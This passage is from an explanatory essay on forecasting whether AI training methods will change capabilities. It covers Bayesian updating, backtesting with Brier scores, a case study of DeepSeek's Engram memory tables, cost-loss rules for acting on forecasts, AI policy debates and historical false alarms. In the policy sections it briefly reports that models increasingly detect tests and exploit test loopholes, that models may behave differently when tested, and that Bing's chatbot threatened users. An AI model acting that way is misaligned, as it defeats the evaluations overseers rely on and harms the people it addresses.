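Panels of forecasters have a longer record, but mostly of predicting when things will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert surveyed is substantially underestimating progress.

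In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, expected the first general AI system in October 2032, later than they had expected at the start of 2025. This is compatible with AI improving on benchmarks faster than experts expect, because other requirements can delay a more demanding milestone. The Metaculus question, for example, also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The later date shows that forecasters now think their earlier estimate was too soon, but it does not prove that estimate wrong, because the event has not happened yet.

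Both records are weak evidence of how well these people judge individual methods. A panel member can extend a trend in benchmark scores without reading a single paper. She may also expect too much from one method and too little from another, and still get the date right because the errors cancel. Conversely, someone who saw in 2021 that compute at answer time would matter could still have been wrong about the year. To test how well a panel judges methods, it would have to forecast the results of named ones, such as whether a particular optimizer will train a large model with 30 percent less compute in an independent test by a stated date.

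A pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 came closer to testing which evidence matters. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast for a two-year period before 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. Both groups then estimated the chance again, supposing that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent.

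Both groups said they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, because many already expected such scores by 2027. The survey was small and recorded only what people thought they would conclude, so it does not show that they were right. But the same reasoning applies to an expert's opinion that the method in the forecaster's paper will probably work, since her forecast date may already assume such savings.

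## Combining the evidence and testing a forecasting rule

The forecaster may have an expert's opinion of the paper, an independent test and a larger training run, and these should not all count equally. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far each should move her estimate. To use it, she has to judge how often methods that matter would produce that evidence, and how often methods that don't matter would produce it too.

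### From a paper to a probability

The rule is easiest to state using odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the method will matter than if it won't. In the example below, a method is "useful" if it leads to a capability change by the forecaster's stated date. The percentages are illustrative.

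She starts at 5 percent (odds of 1:19), half the one-in-ten rate at which published changes to the transformer clearly helped in independent tests. Suppose 80 percent of useful methods pass an independent test, and 10 percent of useless ones pass it too. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 8, so the odds rise to 8:19, a probability of about 30 percent. Suppose 90 percent of useful methods then pass a larger-scale test, compared with 20 percent of useless ones. That ratio is 4.5, so the odds rise to 36:19, a probability of about 65 percent.

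Counting 1,000 methods gives the same answers.

| | Useful | Useless | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Pass the independent test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Also pass the larger-scale test | 36 | 19 | 65% |

Only one useless method in ten passes the independent test, but most of the methods that pass are useless because useless methods outnumbered useful ones 19 to 1 at the start. With the same starting ratio, 10 useful methods and 855 useless ones fail, so a method that fails has about a 1 percent chance of being useful.

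She can partly check these numbers. They imply that 135 of the 1,000 methods pass the independent test, which is close to the one in ten that clearly helped in practice. But a starting figure of 2 percent fits about as well, since 114 methods would then pass. With that figure, the final probability is 42 percent instead of 65. The independent tests did not measure capability changes, so they can't show which starting figure is better. She should repeat the calculation with several starting figures and report the range.

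Opinions enter the calculation the same way. In the experiment with 45 pairs of research ideas, the experts' majority vote picked the better idea about half the time. A vote like that has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the odds.

### Overlapping tests and failed tests

The 65 percent figure assumes that useless methods that passed the independent test are no more likely than other useless methods to pass the larger-scale one, but often they are. If both teams compare the method with the same badly tuned version of AdamW, a useless method that passed once because of the weak baseline will probably pass again. Suppose 60 percent of the 95 remaining useless methods pass the larger test, instead of 20 percent, along with 95 percent of the 40 useful ones. That leaves 57 useless methods and 38 useful ones, so the probability that a remaining method is useful is only 40 percent.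 For each new test, the forecaster should ask how likely a pass was given the earlier passes, because a test that shares its code, data and baseline with an earlier one may add almost no new evidence.

Failed tests can also mislead when a method is scale-dependent. Suppose half of all useful methods show their advantage only in large models, and that these methods pass a small test 10 percent of the time, the same rate as useless ones. Then 55 percent of all useful methods fail the small test, compared with 90 percent of useless ones. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.61 instead of 0.22, and a failure lowers the probability that the method is useful from 5 percent to 3 percent instead of 1 percent. She should make this allowance only if she has some reason to expect the gain to grow with size, such as results at several scales, because otherwise it could be used to excuse any failure.

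A faulty copy of the method can have the same effect, as happened when Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of hyper-connections.

### Questions to ask of a new result

The likelihood ratios depend on the details of each result. Six questions cover most of what the forecaster needs to know, but the evidence behind them varies in strength.

| Question | Why it matters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
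| What exactly is the claim? | State-space models did not replace transformers, but they soon appeared in hybrids | Case histories and judgement |
| How strong was the baseline? | Changing one setting made AdamW twice as fast | Controlled experiments |
| At how many scales did it work? | The gap between LSTMs and transformers grew with compute, while some optimizers' gains may shrink | Controlled experiments on a few methods |
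| Who has replicated it? | Most published changes did not clearly help in another team's code | Two bulk tests covering 70 variants |
| What does it cost in engineering? | Kolmogorov-Arnold networks trained about ten times slower | Case histories and judgement |
| Has a competing laboratory adopted it? | DeepSeek took up Muon after Moonshot had used it | Case histories and judgement |

A competitor gains nothing by making a method's inventors look good, so its decision to adopt the method is some evidence that the method works. But any likelihood ratio for adoption is a guess, because no one has counted the methods that laboratories try and then drop.

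She shouldn't assign a ratio to each of the six answers and multiply them, because that would count the same evidence several times. For example, a laboratory that adopts a rival's method has usually also replicated it at large scale against a strong baseline. It helps to ask first whether the method would amount to a capability change if every reported number were right. If it wouldn't, she can leave her date unchanged without answering the other five questions.

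### Running a backtest

A forecaster can follow all this advice and still have a poor rule. Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts (those whose outcomes are known) as one of the weaknesses of AI forecasting. A *backtest* produces resolved forecasts by applying a rule to past cases, using only what people knew at the time.

She fixes the sampling rule before she looks at any outcomes. She might draw 100 papers at random from all those published in 2023 that claimed to cut the training compute of language models by at least a quarter. A list of methods she remembered would include too many successes, as the six case histories did.

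Next she sets a cutoff date for information. If the rule forecasts 12 months after each paper appears, she may use only what was public by then. That excludes later revisions of the paper, which may contain new results. It also rules out using a current language model to judge the papers, since its training data probably covers what happened next.

She then defines the capability change and sets a time limit. For example, she might require an independent comparison, within 36 months of the paper, showing that the method halves the cost of reaching some level of performance. Someone who hasn't seen the rule's forecasts should decide whether each case meets the definition, because a judge who knows the forecasts may interpret the definition loosely to fit them.

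Finally, she runs the rule and records the hits, false early warnings, misses and lead times. If she changes the rule after seeing the results, she needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

### Three rules and ten invented methods

Suppose an invented dataset contains ten methods, each from a paper that claimed a large gain. We count months from publication and set a time limit of 36 months.

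| Method | Independent test (month 6) | Larger test (month 12) | First released model | Capability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | Passed | Month 20 | Month 20 |
| B | Passed | Passed | Month 15 | Month 24 |
| C | Failed | Not run | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| D | Passed | Passed | Month 16 | None |
| E | Passed | Failed | None | None |
| F to J | Failed | Not run | None | None |

Under the "act on papers" rule, she warns as soon as each paper appears. Under the "wait for release" rule, she warns when a released model first uses the method. Under the staged rule, she warns at month 12 if the method has passed both tests. A warning counts as a hit only if it comes before the capability change.

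| Rule | Hits | False warnings | Misses | Average lead time of hits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on papers | 3 | 7 | 0 | 21 months | 0.37 |
| Wait for release | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 months | 0.27 |
| Staged | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 months | 0.17 |

A forecaster who waits for release misses A and C because the capability change comes with the release. The forecaster catches B only because the first model to use it was minor.

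The *Brier score* in the last column measures how accurate a set of probabilities is. For each method, she subtracts the outcome (1 if the change came, 0 if it didn't) from the probability she gave, squares the difference, and averages the results over all the methods. Zero is perfect, and giving 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. To compare the rules fairly, she uses each one's probabilities from month 12.

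She takes the probabilities for the staged rule from the Bayes example. A method that passed both tests gets 65 percent, one that failed the independent test gets 1 percent, and one that passed the independent test but failed the larger one returns to 5 percent.

| Methods | Probability | Outcome | Squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 each | 0.2450 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9801 | 0.9801 |
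| D | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 | 0.4225 |
| E | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| F to J | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 each | 0.0005 |

The totals add up to 1.6506, and dividing by ten gives 0.165. Someone who acts on papers and gives every method 70 percent would score (3 × 0.09 + 7 × 0.49)/10, or 0.37. Nobody has released a model with any of the methods by month 12, so someone who waits for release still gives each one 5 percent and scores (3 × 0.9025 + 7 × 0.0025)/10, or 0.27.

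More than half of the staged rule's penalty comes from method C, which failed a small test but later mattered. If the rule had given a 10 percent probability to all six methods that failed the independent test, its score would have improved to 0.153, even though five of the six did not matter. This is because the Brier score heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. The score does not account for lead time, so she has to report that too.

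These invented numbers illustrate the scoring but are not evidence that staged rules work, since the dataset could have favoured any of the three rules. A real backtest would also be harder to interpret. If 5 of 100 sampled methods led to a capability change, a rule that always said 5 percent would score 0.0475 and one that always said zero would score 0.05. A score of 0.05 looks excellent beside the invented ones but takes no skill. With only five real changes, one more miss would lower the share of changes caught by 20 percentage points, so she would need several hundred papers to tell two decent rules apart.

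### Engram, from paper to product

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, a memory module developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. An ordinary transformer may need several layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. Engram stores learned information about short sequences of text in a large table, where the model can look it up directly.

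Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, explains the lookup in a similar design from Alibaba. When the model reaches the last word of "New York City", a fixed formula turns "York City" into eight row numbers and "New York City" into eight more. The model reads those 16 rows and joins them into one list of numbers. In both designs, a *gate* then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the result fits the context. The model reads only a few rows for each fragment of text, so a table can add billions of parameters with little extra computation.

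Observers immediately expected Engram to be at the core of DeepSeek's next model, V4, according to a Chinese-language news report, 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek或引入新記憶架構 梁文鋒：當前主流大型模型效率差*. V4 appeared in April, apparently without Engram, since DeepSeek's report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes the Engram parameters as newly introduced. That later model came out in September with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The forecast about V4 was therefore wrong, but a forecast that DeepSeek would release a model with Engram within a year would have come true with four months to spare.

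Engram has clearly been adopted, but it is still unclear whether it amounts to a capability change. The forecaster might ask whether, by the end of 2027, a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without lookup tables will show that the tables halve the training compute needed for the same programming performance.

### What the six questions show

The claim is much smaller than a halving. Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters, trained on the same text with the same computation per fragment. One was an ordinary mixture of experts. For the other, called Engram, they removed 17 of the 72 experts that the model chooses among and used the freed parameters for a memory table. Engram scored higher on all 27 benchmarks, including by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 3.0 on HumanEval, a programming test. The paper's abstract gives a gain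 of 3.4 points on MMLU, but the results table gives 3.0 for that test and 3.4 for a corrected version of it.

But the Engram model needed 46,000 training steps to reach the loss that the ordinary model reached after 50,000, a saving of 8 percent. The true saving may be slightly larger, because a run planned to end at 46,000 steps would probably have finished with a lower loss. The final losses differed by 0.7 percent, which converts roughly to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.15.

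The baseline was strong. It had as many parameters as the Engram model, and both used Muon and DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections. But the comparison has no repeated runs, so the gain on any single benchmark could be noise. The agreement across 27 benchmarks is more convincing, although all 27 test the same two models.

Evidence on scale is limited but encouraging. At two smaller training budgets, 2 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best results came from giving the table 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any one fragment. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gives it about 27 percent, so the small experiments were a good guide to the eventual design. The loss fell by 0.8 percent at the larger of these budgets and by 0.7 percent in the main comparison, which used about ten times as much compute, so there is no sign that the gain grows towards a halving.

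Independent results are mixed. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's researchers tried tables of this kind at different depths and concluded that one layer of lookups was enough. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) found that looking up more rows for each sequence lowered the loss only slightly.

The clearest failure is in *Think Twice* (2026), for which Vollmer, working alone, built two models and gave the larger one a table of 1.8 billion parameters. Training drove the gates almost to zero, and deleting the table changed the loss by less than 0.001. Vollmer suspects that the models' early layers already combined neighbouring words. He also blames *collisions*, in which the formula sends different sequences to the same row, but *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that sharing rows may help by grouping sequences. The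 table's size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Cheng and colleagues improved a 3-billion-parameter model by adding a table of 1.6 billion. Vollmer also found that his training code had not used the optimizer he had chosen. His result should lower the forecaster's estimate a little, mainly because it shows that the method doesn't work in every design.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero, and its score on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, fell by 36.8 points, from 52 percent to about 16. The drop shows that the trained model stores many facts in its tables. It doesn't show how well a model trained without tables would do, because training would have stored some of those facts elsewhere. When Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with an ordinary model trained without tables, Engram led by 0.2 points on PopQA.

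The engineering burden is mostly memory. According to Chen and colleagues, the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take up 203 gigabytes, 40 percent of the stored model. A server can keep them in its ordinary memory instead of on its AI chips, because the words alone determine which rows the model will need, so the server can fetch those rows early. Cheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3 percent with a table of 100 billion parameters. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) reports a similar slowdown, 2.4 to 3.4 percent, when an Alibaba model's table is kept on disks with a cache for common rows. DeepSeek also dropped a small processing step from the module in its product because the benefit did not justify the complexity.

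Alibaba, a competitor, has adopted the idea too. Clubic's French news report *Qwen4-Max* describes a flagship model that Alibaba launched on 16 November, with a table of 328 billion parameters beside a main network of 2.4 trillion. An earlier Alibaba model had a table of 51 billion, so the company kept the method and enlarged the table. This supports lookup tables in general more than Engram in particular. *FactorEngram* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma 3n had already used tables that look up single fragments of text, and that another model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, also looks up short sequences.

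### The estimate, and what would change it

Lookup tables are very probably a real improvement. They are much less likely to halve training compute, and the forecaster has to use judgement to estimate that probability. Since the claimed saving is small, she might start at 1 percent instead of 5. She might then suppose that two large developers would adopt 90 percent of the methods that eventually halve training compute, and 15 percent of the other methods with claims like this one. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises her estimate to about 6 percent. The ratio is modest because a 10 percent saving is enough reason for a company to adopt a method.

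The most useful new evidence would be a comparison of models with and without tables at several sizes, up to at least 100 billion parameters. If the gain grew steadily with size and reached 1.5, and she thinks that result is 12 times as likely for a method that will eventually achieve a halving as for one that won't, her estimate rises to about 42 percent. If the gain stayed near 1.1, and she thinks that result is seven times as likely for a method that will never achieve a halving, her estimate falls below 1 percent.

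The strong results of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can't replace that comparison. Before task-specific training, it roughly matched the larger V4 model with a third of the parameters, but DeepSeek had also changed the attention layers and the training data.

Other observations should change her estimate less. It should rise if small models with very large tables matched much bigger ones at programming, and not only at recalling facts. It should fall if DeepSeek or Alibaba dropped the tables from a later model, as MiniMax did with linear attention. Vollmer plans a 50-billion-parameter table for his next model. If its gates close again with the intended optimizer, small tables and the wrong optimizer will no longer explain the failure.

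## When a forecast is strong enough to act on

Changing a forecast takes almost no effort, so the forecaster should adjust her probability whenever the evidence changes, even if only by one percentage point. But acting on the forecast places a burden on someone. A funder might pay for a replication, a company might delay a release, or a government might restrict what developers can sell. Whether a response makes sense depends on the probability, the burden it imposes, and the harm it would prevent.

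### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a response costs *C* whether or not the capability change comes. If the change comes, the response reduces the harm by *L*. With probability *p* of the change, the response avoids an average loss of *p* × *L*, so

value of acting = *p* × *L* − *C*

Acting on a forecast is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the forecast loss will occur without a response, is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the response and *L* is the loss it would avoid. A response that costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20 is worthwhile when *p* is above 5 percent. One that costs 10 and avoids the same loss is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50 percent.

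The table applies this to the method whose probability rose from 5 to 65 percent as it passed two tests in the Bayes example.

| Evidence so far | Probability | Value of a response costing 1 | Value of a response costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper published | 5% | 0 | −9 |
| Passed an independent test | 30% | 5 | −4 |
| Also passed a larger test | 65% | 12 | 3 |

At 30 percent, the forecast justifies the cheap response, such as paying someone to monitor the method, but not the expensive one, such as restricting its use. The table assumes that the two responses prevent separate losses. If monitoring would avoid half of a loss of 20, a restriction could avoid only the other 10. Since the restriction costs 10, it could at most break even, and only if the change were certain.

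The forecaster doesn't need an exact probability to use the rule. When she started the Bayes example from 2 percent instead of 5, she got 42 percent instead of 65. Both results are far above the 5 percent threshold for monitoring, so she can recommend monitoring with some confidence. But the 50 percent threshold for restriction lies between them, so the case for restriction depends on a starting figure that she can't check.

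She also has to use the probability of the loss, which may be lower than the probability of the capability change. If the change has a 30 percent chance of happening, and would cause a loss only half the time without a response, the probability of the loss is 15 percent.

A good rule can produce many false alarms. Suppose she responds to 20 methods, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 20, and each response costs 1. She spends 20 and on average avoids two losses, totaling 40. About 18 of the 20 responses will look unnecessary afterwards, but without the rule she would have been worse off by 20 on average.

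### The value of waiting

A decision-maker can often wait for a test before choosing whether to act. Suppose a forecast has a 30 percent chance of being right and the response costs 10. If the forecast is right, starting the response now will avoid a loss of 40. The expected value of acting now is 0.3 × 40 − 10, or 2.

Now suppose a perfect test will show whether the change is coming. If she waits for it, she pays the 10 only in the 30 percent of cases where she needs the response, but she starts later and avoids less of the loss. If she can still avoid 25, waiting is worth 0.3 × (25 − 10), or 4.5, which is better than acting now. If she can avoid only 15, waiting is worth 1.5, and she should act now. To find the break-even point, call the loss she can still avoid *R* and set the two values equal:

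0.3 × (*R* − 10) = 2, so *R* ≈ 16.7

A higher probability favours acting now, because she will probably have to pay for the response anyway. If she can still avoid 25 after the test, she should wait only if the probability is below 40 percent.

Real tests give some wrong results. Suppose, as in the Bayes example, that 80 percent of the methods that will matter pass the test, along with 10 percent of those that won't. If she waits and responds only to a pass, she responds correctly in 24 percent of all cases and unnecessarily in 7 percent. With 25 still avoidable, waiting is worth 0.24 × 15 − 0.07 × 10, or 2.9. Waiting is still better than acting now, but its advantage falls from 2.5 with an error-free test to 0.9, so the test is worth at most 0.9 to her. The break-even point rises from 16.7 to about 21.3.

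The same imperfect test is worth much more if it is fast. If the result came soon enough for her to avoid the full 40, testing first would be worth 6.5, and she could spend up to 4.5 on the test without doing worse than if she acted now. A small independent training run can take a few days, while evidence from deployment can take a year or more. By then, the loss she can still avoid may be smaller than the cost of responding, so she would have gained nothing by waiting.

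It also matters whether she can undo the response. Suppose she acts now, and can cancel the response and recover 6 of the 10 if a perfect test later shows it was unnecessary. She gains 30 if the change comes and loses 4 if it doesn't, so acting now is worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 4, or 6.2. That is better than waiting for the same test, even if she could still avoid 25 afterwards. A temporary reporting requirement is closer to this case than a permanent ban is.

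Some losses are also irreversible. For example, a company can't recall copies of a model's parameters once it has published them. If the danger comes from people misusing those copies, a test that finishes after publication can prevent little of the harm.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this choice without agreed values for the cost or the loss. Bengio and colleagues say this "evidence dilemma" arises because AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly, so waiting for conclusive data may expose people to serious harm. Their report deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

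The report does give a reason to expect less from waiting. AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The report also describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under the cost-loss rule, this makes sense if the safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

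Critics of early regulation want stronger evidence before governments act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of these critics and disagrees with them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once people understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required AI developers to write safety commitments and keep them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject it, partly because they thought it emphasised hypothetical risks.

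In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimating the risk from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. This is a serious problem for the cost-loss rule when the possible loss is enormous. If a response costs 1 and could prevent a loss of 10,000, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 0.01 percent, but no backtest could show whether the true probability is 0.01 percent or 0.001 percent. The objection is weaker for a forecast about a training method, because forecasters can count how often similar methods succeeded.

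Early rules can also regulate the wrong thing. Some proposals cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, developers could train an equally capable model that falls below the limit. Casper and colleagues accept that compute can be a poor guide to risk. They defend compute limits for deciding who must register a model with the government, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, but call for more care in using them to restrict deployment.

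### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes that evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than other harms. And a clean record may be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

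They add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it isn't evidence about the size of AI's risks. A company that benefits from waiting could still be right that the evidence is weak.

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process regulation*, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because the reports will supply some of the missing evidence.

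They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one. They think reporting has to be compulsory because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. A lawyer can use an engineer's email about a design fault against the company in court, and some legal guides advise staff to be careful about what they record.

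These rules resemble the response that costs 1 in the first table, but nobody has shown that their cost is that low. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible but don't measure it, and 15 light duties may together be a heavy burden. They point out that large developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding duties, which would make the extra cost small for those companies but not necessarily for others. Incident reports are also worth collecting only if they could change what somebody does, and they can't prevent any loss if no official has the time or authority to act on them.

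The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues single out a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 others for criticism, but it calls for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. The group has since recommended ways for governments to help produce evidence faster, such as encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers from legal action when they test models in good faith. Much of this overlaps with the list of 15 rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which tries to summarise what AI researchers around the world agree on, also recommends that governments set up such disclosure by leading developers.

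They still disagree about burdensome restrictions, and a better estimate of the probability might not settle that disagreement. Two people could both accept a 30 percent chance of a dangerous capability and reach opposite conclusions because one expects a restriction to be ten times as burdensome as the other does. They could also disagree about how much harm a government could still prevent if it waited.

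### Commitments with a trigger

A possible compromise is an *if-then commitment*, in which a company or government states in advance what it will do if a test gives a certain result. An article in the AI policy publication Transformer gives an example from the policy researcher Holden Karnofsky. If a model can replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer may release it only with safeguards that a determined user can't get around, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Until a model reaches that level, the developer only has to prepare the plan and keep testing.

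Preparation increases how much loss can still be avoided when the evidence arrives. In the example above, waiting was worth only 1.5 when a late response could avoid 15. Suppose a plan costs 1 to prepare and lets the response start quickly enough to avoid 25. Waiting with the plan is then worth 4.5 − 1, or 3.5, which is better than acting now. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can all accept the plan, since the expensive part takes effect only if the capability arrives.

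*Transformer* warns that if legislators start work only after a model has reached the trigger, passing a law might take another 24 months. Five methods in the case histories reached a released model, four of them within 19 months of the first signal. A government that waited for a striking paper before drafting a law would therefore often finish too late to affect the first model that used the method. To finish in time, it would need to have the law ready before it knew which method would matter.

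If-then commitments still require judgement. Somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, design tests for them and choose the result that triggers a response. If a test misses a dangerous capability, it won't trigger the response, and a miss is more likely if models behave differently when they detect a test. A trigger based on a released product would also miss systems that developers use only internally.

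The other difficulty is enforcement. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans of this kind in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of them law. A voluntary commitment is hardest to keep when it matters most, because a company's model may reach the trigger just as a competitor is about to release a similar one. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities show that companies sometimes follow through. *Transformer* favours requiring companies to write commitments and keep them, without dictating the content, because nobody yet knows enough to set the right triggers in law. That leaves each company free to choose a trigger that its models are unlikely to reach.

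### How rare are false alarms?

People who favour early action often argue that false alarms are rare. Their best-known evidence is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report on early warnings about health and environmental hazards. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and judged four to be false alarms.

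| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize (corn) in case a crop disease returned. PreventionWeb, in a summary of the report, took the four out of 88 to mean that precaution is "nearly always beneficial". The study can't support that conclusion because Hansen and Tickner found their cases by interviewing experts and searching for regulations that somebody had called unnecessary, not by sampling from all precautionary regulations. The study shows that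 critics were often wrong or premature in the cases they chose to publicise, but it doesn't measure how often regulators were wrong.

The definition also kept the number low. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. This excluded the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, but no regulator restricted the vaccine. A forecaster would count the claim as a false early warning. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

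A different way of choosing cases gives a very different share of false warnings. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who studied 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 percent) false. This isn't a random sample either, because an earlier researcher had selected the cases for being controversial, and it leaves out warnings that nobody noticed.

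Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved true more often than warnings from officials or campaigners, but that the amount of news coverage made no difference. Publicity was also a poor guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Nearly every research signal in AI comes from a recognised company or university, so Mazur's distinction between sources would rarely help a forecaster choose between papers.

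### The swine flu decision

The 1976 flu vaccination campaign shows how officials chose between acting and waiting, and how a false alarm can do more than waste money. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

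One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The official in charge and several colleagues thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in 1957 health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. However, British researchers then infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease would be mild.

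The campaign vaccinated 40 million people before officials suspended it. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the total bill, including compensation and legal costs, was roughly $225 million.

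On financial grounds alone, the decision was easier to defend than the outcome suggests. The 1957 pandemic had cost the country $7 billion and the 1968 pandemic $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, spending $225 million would have been worthwhile at a pandemic probability of about 3 to 6 percent. Hansen and Tickner also think it is not obvious that officials overreacted, given what they knew. But the cost calculation compares mass vaccination only with doing nothing. The government couldn't undo an injection but could have discarded unused vaccine at little further cost, so storing the vaccine while watching for new cases deserved more serious consideration.

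Hansen and Tickner point out that even the false alarms had benefits, including new research on Guillain-Barré syndrome and a national system for monitoring disease. Researchers can also learn something useful from a failed replication of an AI method. But officials could have paid for the research and monitoring without vaccinating 40 million people, so those benefits support cheap early steps more than expensive ones.

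### Crying wolf

False alarms can also make people ignore the next warning. Mazur lists lost credibility among the harms of false alarms, along with wasted money and needless fear. Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on lost credibility, because there are many of them and most are false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report that 74 percent were false over the five years before their study.

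Much of the earlier research on tornadoes, hurricanes and floods found that false alarms had little or no effect on what people did. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter challenged this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. According to Trainor and colleagues, the two economists found that deaths and injuries were 29 to 40 percent more likely in places where a high share of warnings were false. But casualties are an indirect measure, since they don't show whether people heard a warning and ignored it.

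Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. In counties with a higher share of false alarms, people were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual share did not predict how common people *thought* false alarms were, and people disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. If residents don't notice that their county has more false alarms, it is unclear how those alarms change their behaviour. Residents may react to past false alarms without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way that the study did not measure.

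The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster named Spann, who is certain that false alarms killed people in 2011 in Birmingham, where almost 80 percent of warnings were false. But reducing false alarms also has a downside, as the weather service found after 2011, when it missed more storms and gave shorter notice.

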